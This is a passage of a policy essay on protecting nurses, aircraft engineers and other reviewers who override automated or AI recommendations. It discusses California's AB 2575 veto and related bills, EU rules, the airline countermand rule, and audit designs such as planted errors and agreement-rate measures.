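The coalition told the committee that the bill would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements" and create perverse incentives over liability. It pointed out that the bill covered simple tools hospitals have used for years, such as medication safety alerts. Technology groups added that it could cover note-taking and scheduling programs. They also objected to a ban on technology that would replace or limit professional judgement, because software that screens scans for cancer has arguably replaced part of a radiologist's judgement for years.

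The April amendments addressed several of these complaints. They removed the ban on replacing judgement, dropped disclosures to patients and limited the bill to software that informs clinical decisions. But the narrower definition no longer expressly mentioned programs based on clinical guidelines, so it might have excluded an older sepsis alert whose criteria experts had set by hand.

The coalition still opposed the bill in August. It wrote in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators, that health care providers use AI to assist with care, not to make care decisions. If so, a ban on punishing overrides should affect them little. The coalition's objection about the oversight of clinical quality is stronger. A hospital that retrained a nurse after a string of bad overrides might have to defend itself against a retaliation complaint, and that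 prospect could discourage it from acting even if it would win.

### The veto of AB 2575

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, summarises his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill's ban on retaliation would require the Labor Commissioner, the state official who investigates workers' complaints, to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. He gave no reason for rejecting the bill's bar on the superseding-cause defence, which the veto also stopped.

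His objection has some force, because a hospital accused of punishing an override would usually reply that it had punished poor care. The commissioner might then have to judge whether withholding fluids from a patient with failing kidneys met the standard of care, a question on which doctors disagree.

An investigator can often decide why an employer acted without deciding whether the employee was right. When airline workers complain of retaliation, the US Department of Labor already asks whether they reasonably believed they were reporting a violation, and it does not have to assess the aircraft itself. California could have used a similar test, or let the nursing and medical boards advise on the clinical question. The veto message is therefore a better argument for changing who decides these complaints than for leaving nurses without protection.

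National Nurses United responded the same day with a statement, carried by Targeted News Service, saying the veto gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. That is an exaggeration, because other employment and whistleblower laws still apply, but none of the AI bills Newsom signed gives nurses the protection they asked for. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for, and that both of the bills they lost would have protected health workers.

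### What California did enact

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association had also sponsored. It forbids health facilities from letting AI independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and imposes a duty to preserve professional judgement. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, which requires facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when software informs their care of a patient.

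An earlier version of the California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) was stricter. It would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional used independent judgement when approving any decision based on it. A hospital can take reasonable steps, such as writing a policy and running a course, and still have nurses who follow every alert.

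The new law might help a nurse indirectly. If a hospital threatens to discipline her for using her judgement, her lawyer could argue that it has not taken reasonable steps to preserve that judgement. The law is too new for any court to have ruled on this. According to a June summary of the bill by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state legislation, medical boards would deal with violations by physicians, and licensing boards could seek court orders. Neither would restore the pay of a nurse who had already been suspended.

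The law protects judgement only within a professional's scope of practice, which for a staff nurse generally doesn't include ordering a smaller dose. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of the signings, puts AB 1979 under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The heading fairly describes who gains most, because doctors have more formal authority to preserve.

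California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", requires a human decision when an employer disciplines or dismisses a worker. It bans employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions, which no other American state does, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then tell the worker about the system's role and, on request, describe the data it used.

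In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected to its notification requirements for even "the most innocuous tools". The 2026 bill lost further protections in the legislature. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) lists the lost protections as an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer follow the law, and coverage of contractors.

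SB 947 would help an expert whom a program had marked for dismissal for frequent overrides. A supervisor would have to review the case and might notice that most of the overrides were right. But the supervisor could also confirm the dismissal for the reason the program gave, because the law still allows the penalty for overriding and only requires a person to approve it. An employer could also comply by using a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software, which is a common weakness of human review.

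Because of the word "solely" in both SB 947 and AB 2575, an employer can avoid the outright ban in SB 947 by adding a second decision-maker, and could have avoided the ban in AB 2575 by adding a second reason for the punishment.

### The AI Act's human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

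Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly makes overriding easier. A recruiter who can reject a ranking with one click has less reason to accept it than one who must first file a request. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly forbids an employer to punish the recruiter for overriding a ranking. A lawyer could argue that someone who faces dismissal for an override lacks the "authority" Article 26 requires, and many European countries already make employers justify a dismissal. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the recruiter would not receive that money.

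Most of this does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The later date would normally apply to a sepsis model that counts as a medical device.

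Article 14 could also raise a problem for VioGén, the Spanish system that rates the danger women face from violent partners. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police software that assesses a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Spanish officers may raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, which seems to conflict with Article 14's power to disregard or reverse an output. The ministry could reply that the restriction protects women and that Article 14 requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. It might also argue that a fixed formula designed by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

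### Protection from dismissal for platform overseers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further but covers far fewer people. It applies to companies that organise work through an app, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing services. Under Article 10, these platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to override automated decisions. Member states must protect them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job.

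This provision bans retaliation, and the directive does not limit the ban to punishment based solely on an override. The ban removes much of F for a reviewer who reinstates a driver after the software has flagged the account for fraud. Employers could still discipline reviewers for careless work, so the two sides will probably argue over which overrides count as doing the job. The directive does nothing comparable to raise G, the penalty for a reviewer who approves every suspension.

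The same article requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Combined with the protection for overseers, this is stronger than SB 947's requirement, because a platform may not punish that person for disagreeing with the software. It also complements the SCHUFA ruling, which treats some scores as decisions but does not protect an employee who departs from a score.

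A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. It is too early to say reliably how many did so in full, and the European Commission usually takes weeks or months to open proceedings against those that are late. If a state missed the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but a reviewer generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. So whether a platform in Europe may fire someone for overruling its software still depends on the country. The directive doesn't protect nurses, police officers or recruiters outside platform work.

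## Aircraft maintenance and inspections that production managers cannot reverse

Most of these laws try to protect the person who overrides the software, but an older rule in airline maintenance protects the decision itself. When an inspector at an American airline rejects certain kinds of work, the managers who need the aircraft back in service may not reverse the rejection.

### Who may release an aircraft

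After maintenance, an aircraft may not fly until someone with the right authority has signed for the work. In Britain and the European Union, the signature goes on a certificate of release to service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* allows authorised staff to sign only after verifying that their organisation has properly done all the work ordered and that there are "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". The authority's guidance, *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance*, gives examples of such non-compliances, including significant cracking, serious fuel leaks and an overdue safety fix that the regulator has ordered.

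Certifying engineers sign the maintenance certificate. They need a licence that covers the type of aircraft, according to *145.A.35 — Certifying staff and support staff*, a guide by the training company Sofema. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) holds them fully responsible for the maintenance the certificate covers and for any items it lists as deferred.

A manager who wants the aircraft therefore has to obtain an engineer's signature.

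### Required inspections and the countermand rule

Some maintenance jobs could endanger a flight if done badly or with the wrong part. The American rules, in eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, require each airline to list these jobs in its manual and have a second person inspect the finished work. This check, called a required inspection, is separate from scheduled inspections, which look for wear or damage.

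Section 121.365 requires a company that does both maintenance and required inspections to keep the two functions separate below the level of the manager responsible for both. Under section 121.371, nobody may inspect their own work. Inspectors must have the right certificate and training, and they work under an inspection unit. The airline keeps a list of inspectors' names and the inspections each may perform, and gives each inspector a written description of their authority and its limits.

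Under section 121.369, an airline's manual must contain procedures that stop anyone from reversing an inspector's decision on a required inspection. The only exceptions are the inspection unit's supervisors and the manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance.

Suppose a mechanic replaces part of an aircraft's flight controls overnight, and an inspector rejects the work at 2 a.m., four hours before the flight is due to leave. The production manager can have the mechanic redo the job and then ask for another inspection. The manager can also appeal to the inspector's supervisor, or to the executive in charge of both production and inspection. But neither the production manager nor anyone in flight operations or sales may declare the work acceptable.

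A nurse who needs a physician's signature for an override, as Melissa Beebe said she did, has to make the extra effort to get it. At the airline, the inspector only has to reject the work, and the manager has to find someone senior enough to overrule the inspector. But the rule does little about the penalty an inspector expects for a wrong rejection. An airline could obey the rule and still give a stubborn inspector the worst shifts, which falls under the separate law against retaliation.

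The rules also limit formal authority to people with the required training, so a production manager can't pick a friendly but unqualified colleague to approve the work. However, an inspector can be qualified without having demonstrated skill. Airlines must monitor how well their inspection programme performs and correct its deficiencies, but these sections don't require them to count how often each inspector's rejections prove justified.

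It is hard to say how much safety the countermand rule adds. *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* (Meissner, 2025) credits regular inspections and functional checks with extraordinarily high levels of safety, but this applies to the whole maintenance system, and the countermand rule is a small part of it.

### Schedules, staffing and commercial pressure

Without overruling the inspector, a manager can allow only 20 minutes for an inspection that needs an hour. The inspector may refuse to finish early, but will have to refuse again each night that the schedule stays the same.

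Staff shortages make this kind of pressure more likely. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports that many airlines rely on compulsory overtime and that experienced technicians are retiring. It cites research in which fatigue contributed to 20% to 30% of maintenance incidents.

Engineers have also complained of direct threats. Aircraft Engineers International, which represents licensed engineers, told its members at a congress in Malta that pressure to overlook safety issues was steadily increasing and that some engineers faced dismissal for reporting malpractice. AVweb's *Aircraft Engineers Warn Of Safety Lapses*, which reported this, is undated and may be old. It doesn't mention AI, and it notes that the group is not an unbiased observer. The complaint shows that engineers can have formal authority and still fear dismissal, but not how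 common the problem is now.

### What AI does in aircraft maintenance

Airlines use AI to predict which parts will fail and to check images of aircraft for damage. Some programs analyse engine temperatures, pressures and vibrations for early signs of trouble, while others check images from cameras and drones for cracks and corrosion in the airframe. Miller and colleagues describe a GE Aerospace tool that examines images of engine blades and that the company says halves inspection time. Other programs search years of maintenance records for recurring faults, or fit repairs into an aircraft's time at the gate. Aer Lingus is introducing an AI planning platform, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*, and EASA (2025) reports that the Lufthansa Group has investigated a language model for troubleshooting.

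Software that decides which parts need no inspection is harder to check than software that flags suspicious blades, because an engineer can examine a flagged blade but nobody looks at the skipped parts. Meissner notes that the vast majority of inspections find no defect, and that possible savings push manufacturers and airlines to replace inspections with automated monitoring.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An airline carries out 10,000 scheduled inspections a year, and 50 of them find a defect. A program then selects 1,000 inspections as worthwhile, including 48 of those 50. The airline saves 9,000 inspections and leaves two defects in place. No manager has overruled an inspector, and no log of overrides would show that anything had happened. If the two defects are loose cabin panels, the airline has probably made a good bargain, and if one is a crack in a wing it has made a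 terrible one. (Human inspectors miss defects too, so a program that caught some of those might be safer overall.)

Meissner finds that the industry has so far used AI only for non-critical tasks, partly because regulators have given little guidance on how to certify AI systems.

Under the American rules for twin-engine aircraft on long routes far from an airport, monitoring adds to human checks without replacing them. The airline must monitor engine condition to catch deterioration early. It must also check the aircraft immediately before each flight, and an authorised person must sign to confirm that the check is complete. The airline must normally avoid working on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit. If it can't, a different technician must work on each engine or a second qualified person must directly supervise the work. Either way, somebody must test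 the result on the ground.

That last rule guards against one person repeating a mistake and disabling both engines. A monitoring program creates a similar danger on a larger scale, because the same error may affect its assessments of both engines and of every other engine of that type in the fleet.

### What maintenance staff think of AI

Miller and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University surveyed maintenance staff online between June 2025 and February 2026, received 102 complete responses and published the results in July. About 37% of respondents trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and the rest did not trust it. Only 29% would let an AI agent decide without their intervention.

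The wish to keep control was much stronger, as 89% called it extremely or very important to be able to override AI and stay informed and engaged. The paper reports 96%, which includes people who called it only somewhat important. The question also combined overriding AI with staying informed, so someone who mostly wanted to stay informed would have given the same answer as someone who wanted a veto. Similarly, the paper reports that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but 52% were only "somewhat" confident of this.

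Even if the sample were random, the 37% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. It may not have been random, because the paper gives no response rate and doesn't explain how the respondents were found. A third of them were managers, and another 30% were neither managers nor technicians. The published results also don't show whether employers let these people override the software or what happens to them when they do, which matters most for assessing institutional pressure.

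### A trial of alerts and nudges

Dela Peña (2026), in *Quantifying Safety-II in Aviation Maintenance*, tested software that reads the notes technicians leave for the next shift but does not recommend repairs. One note read "Checked actuator – appears OK, follow up next shift", without identifying the actuator or what to follow up. The software flagged the gaps, and the technician who received the note chose to fill them in.

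The trial had three phases. In the first, the software only measured the notes. In the second, it showed alerts, which staff could ignore. In the third, the interface added nudges, such as a box to confirm that the next technician had acknowledged the handover. Compared with the earlier trend, sign-off errors fell by about 30% when the alerts began and by a further 28% when the nudges began.

These results are weak evidence. Dela Peña did not randomise the phases, and the paper describes its single site as a repair facility "or" a training laboratory. It does not give the number of tasks, and it reports a value of about 1.5 for a ratio that cannot exceed 1. The text also claims that the nudges produced the larger drop and that errors kept falling afterwards, which the paper's own estimates contradict. Errors rose by 8.3% a week in the first phase. Multiplying that trend by the reported changes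 gives

1.083 × 0.913 ≈ 0.989

after the alerts, a fall of about 1% a week, and

0.989 × 1.014 ≈ 1.003

after the nudges, which is practically flat. An increase of 8.3% a week would double the error rate in about nine weeks. If that was a temporary bad patch, errors would probably have levelled off without any software.

The design is still worth copying. Technicians were prompted to write a clearer note whatever they had decided about the aircraft, which added work without favouring one decision. The organisation also kept the results out of individual appraisals and discipline, so staff had little reason to hide an unclear note or argue with the alert.

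### Could a manager cite the software against an engineer?

There seems to be no documented case of a manager citing AI output to overrule a certifying engineer. Such a dispute might never be reported outside the company, so the lack of a public record is only mildly reassuring. The risk is foreseeable because the software is already in use and there was commercial pressure before it was introduced.

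A program might predict that a part will last another month, while an engineer inspecting the aircraft finds it more worn than expected and wants to replace it that night. If the manager cites the prediction as a reason to wait, the countermand rule may not protect the engineer's decision, because it covers required inspections of finished work rather than routine checks for wear. The engineer can refuse to sign the release, but the manager might ask another authorised engineer to sign instead.

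The first engineer's best protection is probably to write the defect down. Under the British rule, the second engineer may not sign if there is a known non-compliance that endangers flight safety, and a written report makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know. A report that includes measurements, such as the length of a crack, is also harder to dismiss than a vague concern.

Suppose an in-flight failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary cancellation. The threshold that serves the people affected, L/(L + B), is then 1/1,001, so the engineer should ground the aircraft if the chance of failure is above about 0.1%. Now suppose the engineer expects the airline to impose a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary cancellation and 9 for releasing an unsafe aircraft. The engineer's own threshold is then 10%, so the engineer would release an aircraft with a 5% chance of failure, even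 though the airline punishes the dangerous mistake more heavily.

Managers under pressure to keep flights on time would not always side with the software. If it predicted a failure that night and the engineer saw nothing wrong, a manager might praise the engineer's experience. Protection that covered only disagreements with AI would miss cases where the engineer gives in to the schedule and ignores a correct warning.

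### Europe's unfinished rules

EASA is writing rules on AI that may eventually cover these situations. Its plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulation on keeping aircraft airworthy among those it intends to amend, and maintenance organisations among those affected. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal, which sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, but by September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. The agency had planned to publish it in 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but had not done so by September.

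In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains how it would treat software used by organisations such as repair companies. A tool may not need formal qualification, meaning proof that it is fit for the task, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without this check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

A program that marks possible cracks for an engineer who examines every blade might therefore not need qualification, but one that decides which blades go unexamined should. The first case depends largely on whether the engineer examines the blades "independently". Engineers who see the software's verdict first may look less carefully, as radiologists did in the experiments on automation bias, and their signatures would not show whether they had. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

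In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on advanced automation, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. Neither this guidance nor the November proposal yet gives engineers a new right to overrule software.

### What could work on a hospital ward

The written description of an inspector's authority would be the easiest feature for hospitals to copy. Inspectors know which decisions are theirs, but nurses are often less sure. A hospital could give each nurse a page listing the treatments they may stop and who may reverse the decision.

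A hospital could also have objections decided by someone who is not responsible for following the protocol or freeing beds. In Adam Hart's dispute, the charge nurse ran the shift and also answered his clinical objection. Under a rule like the airlines', she could have disagreed with him but could not have ordered the infusion to go ahead. A physician would have made that decision, even if none had overheard the argument. Hart would not have needed the right to prescribe, just as an inspector can reject a repair without redoing it.

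The time needed for second reviews is a serious obstacle. If a hospital has 100 sepsis alerts a day and a second clinician spends ten minutes on each, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours a day. Airlines limit the work by requiring second inspections only for jobs that could endanger the flight. If the hospital reviewed only the alerts that led to a treatment that could seriously harm the patient, and there were five of those a day, the reviews would take 50 minutes.

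Delay is more dangerous in a hospital, because a patient with untreated sepsis gets sicker while people argue, whereas an aircraft on the ground stays safe and the worst result is usually a cancelled flight. A nurse's objection should therefore stop only the disputed step, and only until a physician reaches the bedside. Hart's patient could have had her vital signs taken and her blood tested in the meantime. Hospitals need to decide in advance whether the infusion starts or waits when no physician can come within minutes, and the answer may be different for patients with failing kidneys.

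## Oversight designs that match deference to skill

A rule that pauses treatment whenever a nurse objects applies even when her objection is mistaken. Ideally, experts would override the software in the kinds of cases where they tend to be right and follow it in the rest. Several procedures could bring an organisation closer to that, though most take staff time and managers can misuse all of them.

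### The reviewer who makes a bad tool acceptable

The simplest procedure is to have a person review the software's output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as the default safeguard in American public policy on AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and argues they can make matters worse.

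People are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so a human reviewer gives little protection. Yet having one reassures everyone else, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the tool harms someone, the blame shifts to the reviewer. Green wants agencies to show that people can review a tool's output before the agencies deploy it. He adds in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that reviewers have many cases and are "on a tight schedule".

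Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that review can work under four conditions. The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the case and the tool, be able to pay attention and act on a decision, and want to prevent the harm. A nurse who can stop an infusion but doesn't know why the alert appeared may lack the necessary knowledge. A naviHealth coordinator with 40 patients may have the power and knowledge but too little time to use them.

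Whether reviewers want to prevent harm depends on their employer as well as on themselves. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), employees were supposed to check the demands and could in theory override them, but many let them through without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. The report also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

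Green and Sterz's group would both reject a reviewer who can only sign off on decisions. They differ mainly on who has to prove what, and when. Green's order seems right for a new tool, because otherwise an ineffective reviewer will fail real people before anyone finds out. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites evidence that some organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

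EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) agrees with Green that nobody should deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Taken literally, this would rule out a sepsis alert that is wrong six times in seven, even if nurses can examine the patient quickly and the alert saves lives. The rule works better for software that acts unless someone stops it.

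### Judging the case before seeing the answer

Nurses who see an alert before they see the patient may look mainly for signs that confirm it. A hospital can ask them to record their own judgement before showing them the software's output. It can then compare their first and final judgements to see whether the software improves their decisions. If a nurse is right in 80 of 100 first judgements and 86 of her final ones, the software is helping her, but if only 74 of her final ones are right, she would do better without it.

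Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations of the AI's reasoning. But they also accepted fewer correct ones, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort.

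Forcing also fails in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People also do not always defend an answer they have already given. The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers.

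*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. The EDPS suggests asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation only where time is not critical, which would exclude many sepsis alerts. A manager could also misuse these initial decisions by ranking staff on how often they match the software. Staff would then try to guess the software's recommendation, and their answers would no longer be independent.

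### Telling staff where the tool fails

A nurse who knows that one alert in seven is right will treat an alert differently from a nurse who thinks six in seven are. The accuracy figure has to come from the nurse's own hospital, because the same model at the same cut-off performs differently from one hospital to the next. It also has to be broken down by patient group, because a dialysis nurse who knows only a program's overall record can't tell whether it works for her patients.

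The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* explains that such blind spots can arise when a model is trained on data from too few people like the one it is assessing. The model can then make a wrong prediction, and a reviewer may not easily spot the error.

Support for this design is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to a system's failures during training reduced the bias. Sterz and colleagues say that training people and showing them how confident the software is have inconsistent benefits. Explanations also have mixed results. In five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A warning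 that the tool does badly with dialysis patients will therefore probably help more if it comes with a quick way to check the tool's answer.

Language models add a difficulty because they calculate probabilities for the next piece of text. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions against reading these as the probability that a conclusion is correct.

Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a technique in which software offers a set of possible answers that will contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions than people with a free choice. But the 95% is an average over many cases. The right answer may be missing from the set in up to one case in 20, and an expert who knows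 the right answer then can't choose it.

A hospital that treats 20 dialysis patients a year for suspected sepsis will need several years to measure the tool's error rate on them, and a vendor update can make the figures obsolete. Managers can also misuse the figures by quoting a high overall accuracy to dismiss an objection about an unusual patient. They can also give staff a long list of known faults, mainly so that they can later claim the staff had been warned.

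### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

When the EDPS lists what reviewers may have to do, it mentions explaining a rejected output but not an accepted one. Extra work for overrides alone raises the override threshold. If both choices require the same written reason, which takes work c, the expert overrides when

(1 − q)F + c < qG + c.

q is again the probability that the software is wrong, and F and G are the penalties for wrongly overriding it and wrongly complying with it. The c on each side cancels, so the threshold is the same as if nobody had to write anything.

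Requiring experts to give reasons for accepting recommendations, as well as for overriding them, creates more writing. Staff who make 1,000 decisions and override 50 recommendations would write 1,000 reasons rather than 50. The organisation could instead require a reason in a random tenth of cases, whichever way the expert decides. Staff would then write 100 reasons, and accepting a recommendation would still involve the same expected work as overriding it.

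The reasons staff give for following or overriding an AI recommendation are useful only if they are specific. "The score lacks context" and "agree with alert" fit any case, so a good form would ask for one fact about the patient that supports the decision. Even this form can fail if managers read only the reasons for overrides, or if staff let a language model write all the reasons.

### Planted errors

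None of these procedures shows whether staff notice mistakes. An organisation can test this by inserting known mistakes and counting how many staff catch. Security services do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional dangerous items to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends it as a model because people who supervise a system that seldom fails gradually stop paying attention.

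Planting an error in a current patient's record to test whether a reviewer catches it could kill the patient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) would allow such tests only where they neither affect individuals nor impair the reviewer's work, and would record both accuracy and speed. A hospital could plant the errors in past patients' records and mix these into a review queue. It could also reveal a test as soon as a nurse accepts the wrong recommendation, before anyone acts on it, but the nurse might then start to suspect that real alerts are tests.

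A hospital that plants only false alarms will train nurses to dismiss alerts, so it should also plant fake patients who are ill but whom the software has rated healthy. Planted errors that are too obvious make nurses seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Frequent errors may do the same, because people who expect a mistake every hour probably look harder than people who expect one a year. If managers punish nurses for the errors they miss, colleagues will soon warn each other which patients are fake.

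### Two wards with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical audit, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are planted errors and the rest are correct. Both wards follow the software 95% of the time, so each overrides it 50 times. Ward A catches 16 of the planted errors and Ward B catches 4.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 950 | 950 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 4 |
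| Errors followed | 4 | 16 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 34 | 46 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 38 | 62 |

A ward that picked its 50 overrides at random would catch one error on average, so even Ward B does better than chance. The difference between the wards is too large to be explained by luck. If Ward B had caught 12, the difference could easily have been luck. Similarly, two planted errors a year are far too few to judge an individual nurse's skill.

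A ward that followed every recommendation would have made 20 wrong decisions, fewer than either Ward A or Ward B. Whether the overrides were worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ward A prevented 16 errors but made 34 needless overrides, so its overrides were worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless override (34/16). Ward B prevented 4 errors and made 46 needless overrides, so its threshold is 11.5 times (46/4).

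Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish error detection from synergy, in which people and software together do better than either alone. A hospital can measure detection by planting errors. If it wants synergy, it also has to count needless overrides, because otherwise it may praise a ward that catches every error by rejecting nearly every recommendation.

### Why a target for agreement does harm

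The agreement rate depends on three things. Let s be the share of recommendations that are right, d the share of wrong ones that staff override, and f the share of right ones that they override. Then

agreement = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − d).

In the audit, s is 0.98. Ward A has d = 0.8 and f of about 3.5%, Ward B has d = 0.2 and f of about 4.7%, and staff in both agree with the software 95% of the time. Staff who caught every error and made no needless overrides would agree 98% of the time, while staff who checked nothing would agree 100%. The agreement rate therefore becomes a weaker measure of how well people check the software as the software becomes more accurate.

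If managers demanded 97% agreement, each ward would have to give up 20 of its 50 overrides. If Ward A dropped them at random, it would catch about ten errors instead of 16. In practice it might catch even fewer, because staff under pressure would probably keep the overrides that nobody disputes. The naviHealth length-of-stay target was similar. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

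An organisation that wants to show its reviewers are paying attention may favour the opposite target, a cap on agreement. Data protection guidance gives it some reason to worry about high agreement. In a 2019 statement, Britain's ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the software's recommendation, and Green discusses guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. If managers told Ward B to reduce its agreement to 90%, staff would have to override 50 more recommendations. If they picked these at random from the 950 they now follow, they would catch about one more error and reject about 49 correct recommendations.

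The EDPS suggests override frequency and error detection rate as possible performance measures for oversight. The detection rate is much better, because if managers set a target for override frequency, staff can meet it without checking anything.

Very high agreement, like that of the Spanish police with VioGén, is still a good reason to look more closely, and the EDPS wants auditors to do so. Very fast agreement is stronger evidence that staff aren't checking the recommendations. If it takes 20 seconds to open a patient's record and someone approves a recommendation in three, they have not read the record. But a slow approval doesn't prove that anyone checked, and a compulsory 20-second delay would mostly make staff wait rather than check.

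An auditor who finds fast approvals should check the caseload before blaming anyone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not measurably change that rate, though the number of cases was small. It did seem to pull people further towards the wrong answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

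### Checking outcomes on both sides

Planted errors show how staff handle mistakes that someone anticipated. To learn how staff handle mistakes nobody anticipated, an organisation has to check the outcomes of real decisions, including those where staff followed the recommendation as well as those where they overrode it. If reviewers look only at overrides, they will find only the mistakes that overriding caused, and staff will conclude that following the software is safer for them.

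The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decisions. In Ward B, a random 10% of the 950 recommendations followed would contain 1.6 of the 16 errors on average, and nearly one time in five it would contain none. Reviewers can find more errors by sampling more heavily where the stakes are high or the software was unsure, as the EDPS also advises. The EDPS adds that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have been done, and that it doesn't help people whose cases aren't picked.

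Reviewers sometimes can't find out whether an alert was right. A blood test showed whether Melissa Beebe's patient had sepsis, so a reviewer could mark that alert as wrong. But if a nurse follows an alert and gives antibiotics, the patient's recovery doesn't show whether there was an infection. The study of bail judges needed a large dataset and nearly random assignment of cases to get round this problem, and few hospitals have either. Reviewers who know the outcome may also judge a reasonable decision too harshly, so they should first read the case without knowing how it ended.

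### Wider discretion for a good record

If some people's overrides are much better than others', an organisation can let those people override freely and ask the rest to get a second opinion. This is tempting because about one judge in ten beat the algorithm in the bail study.

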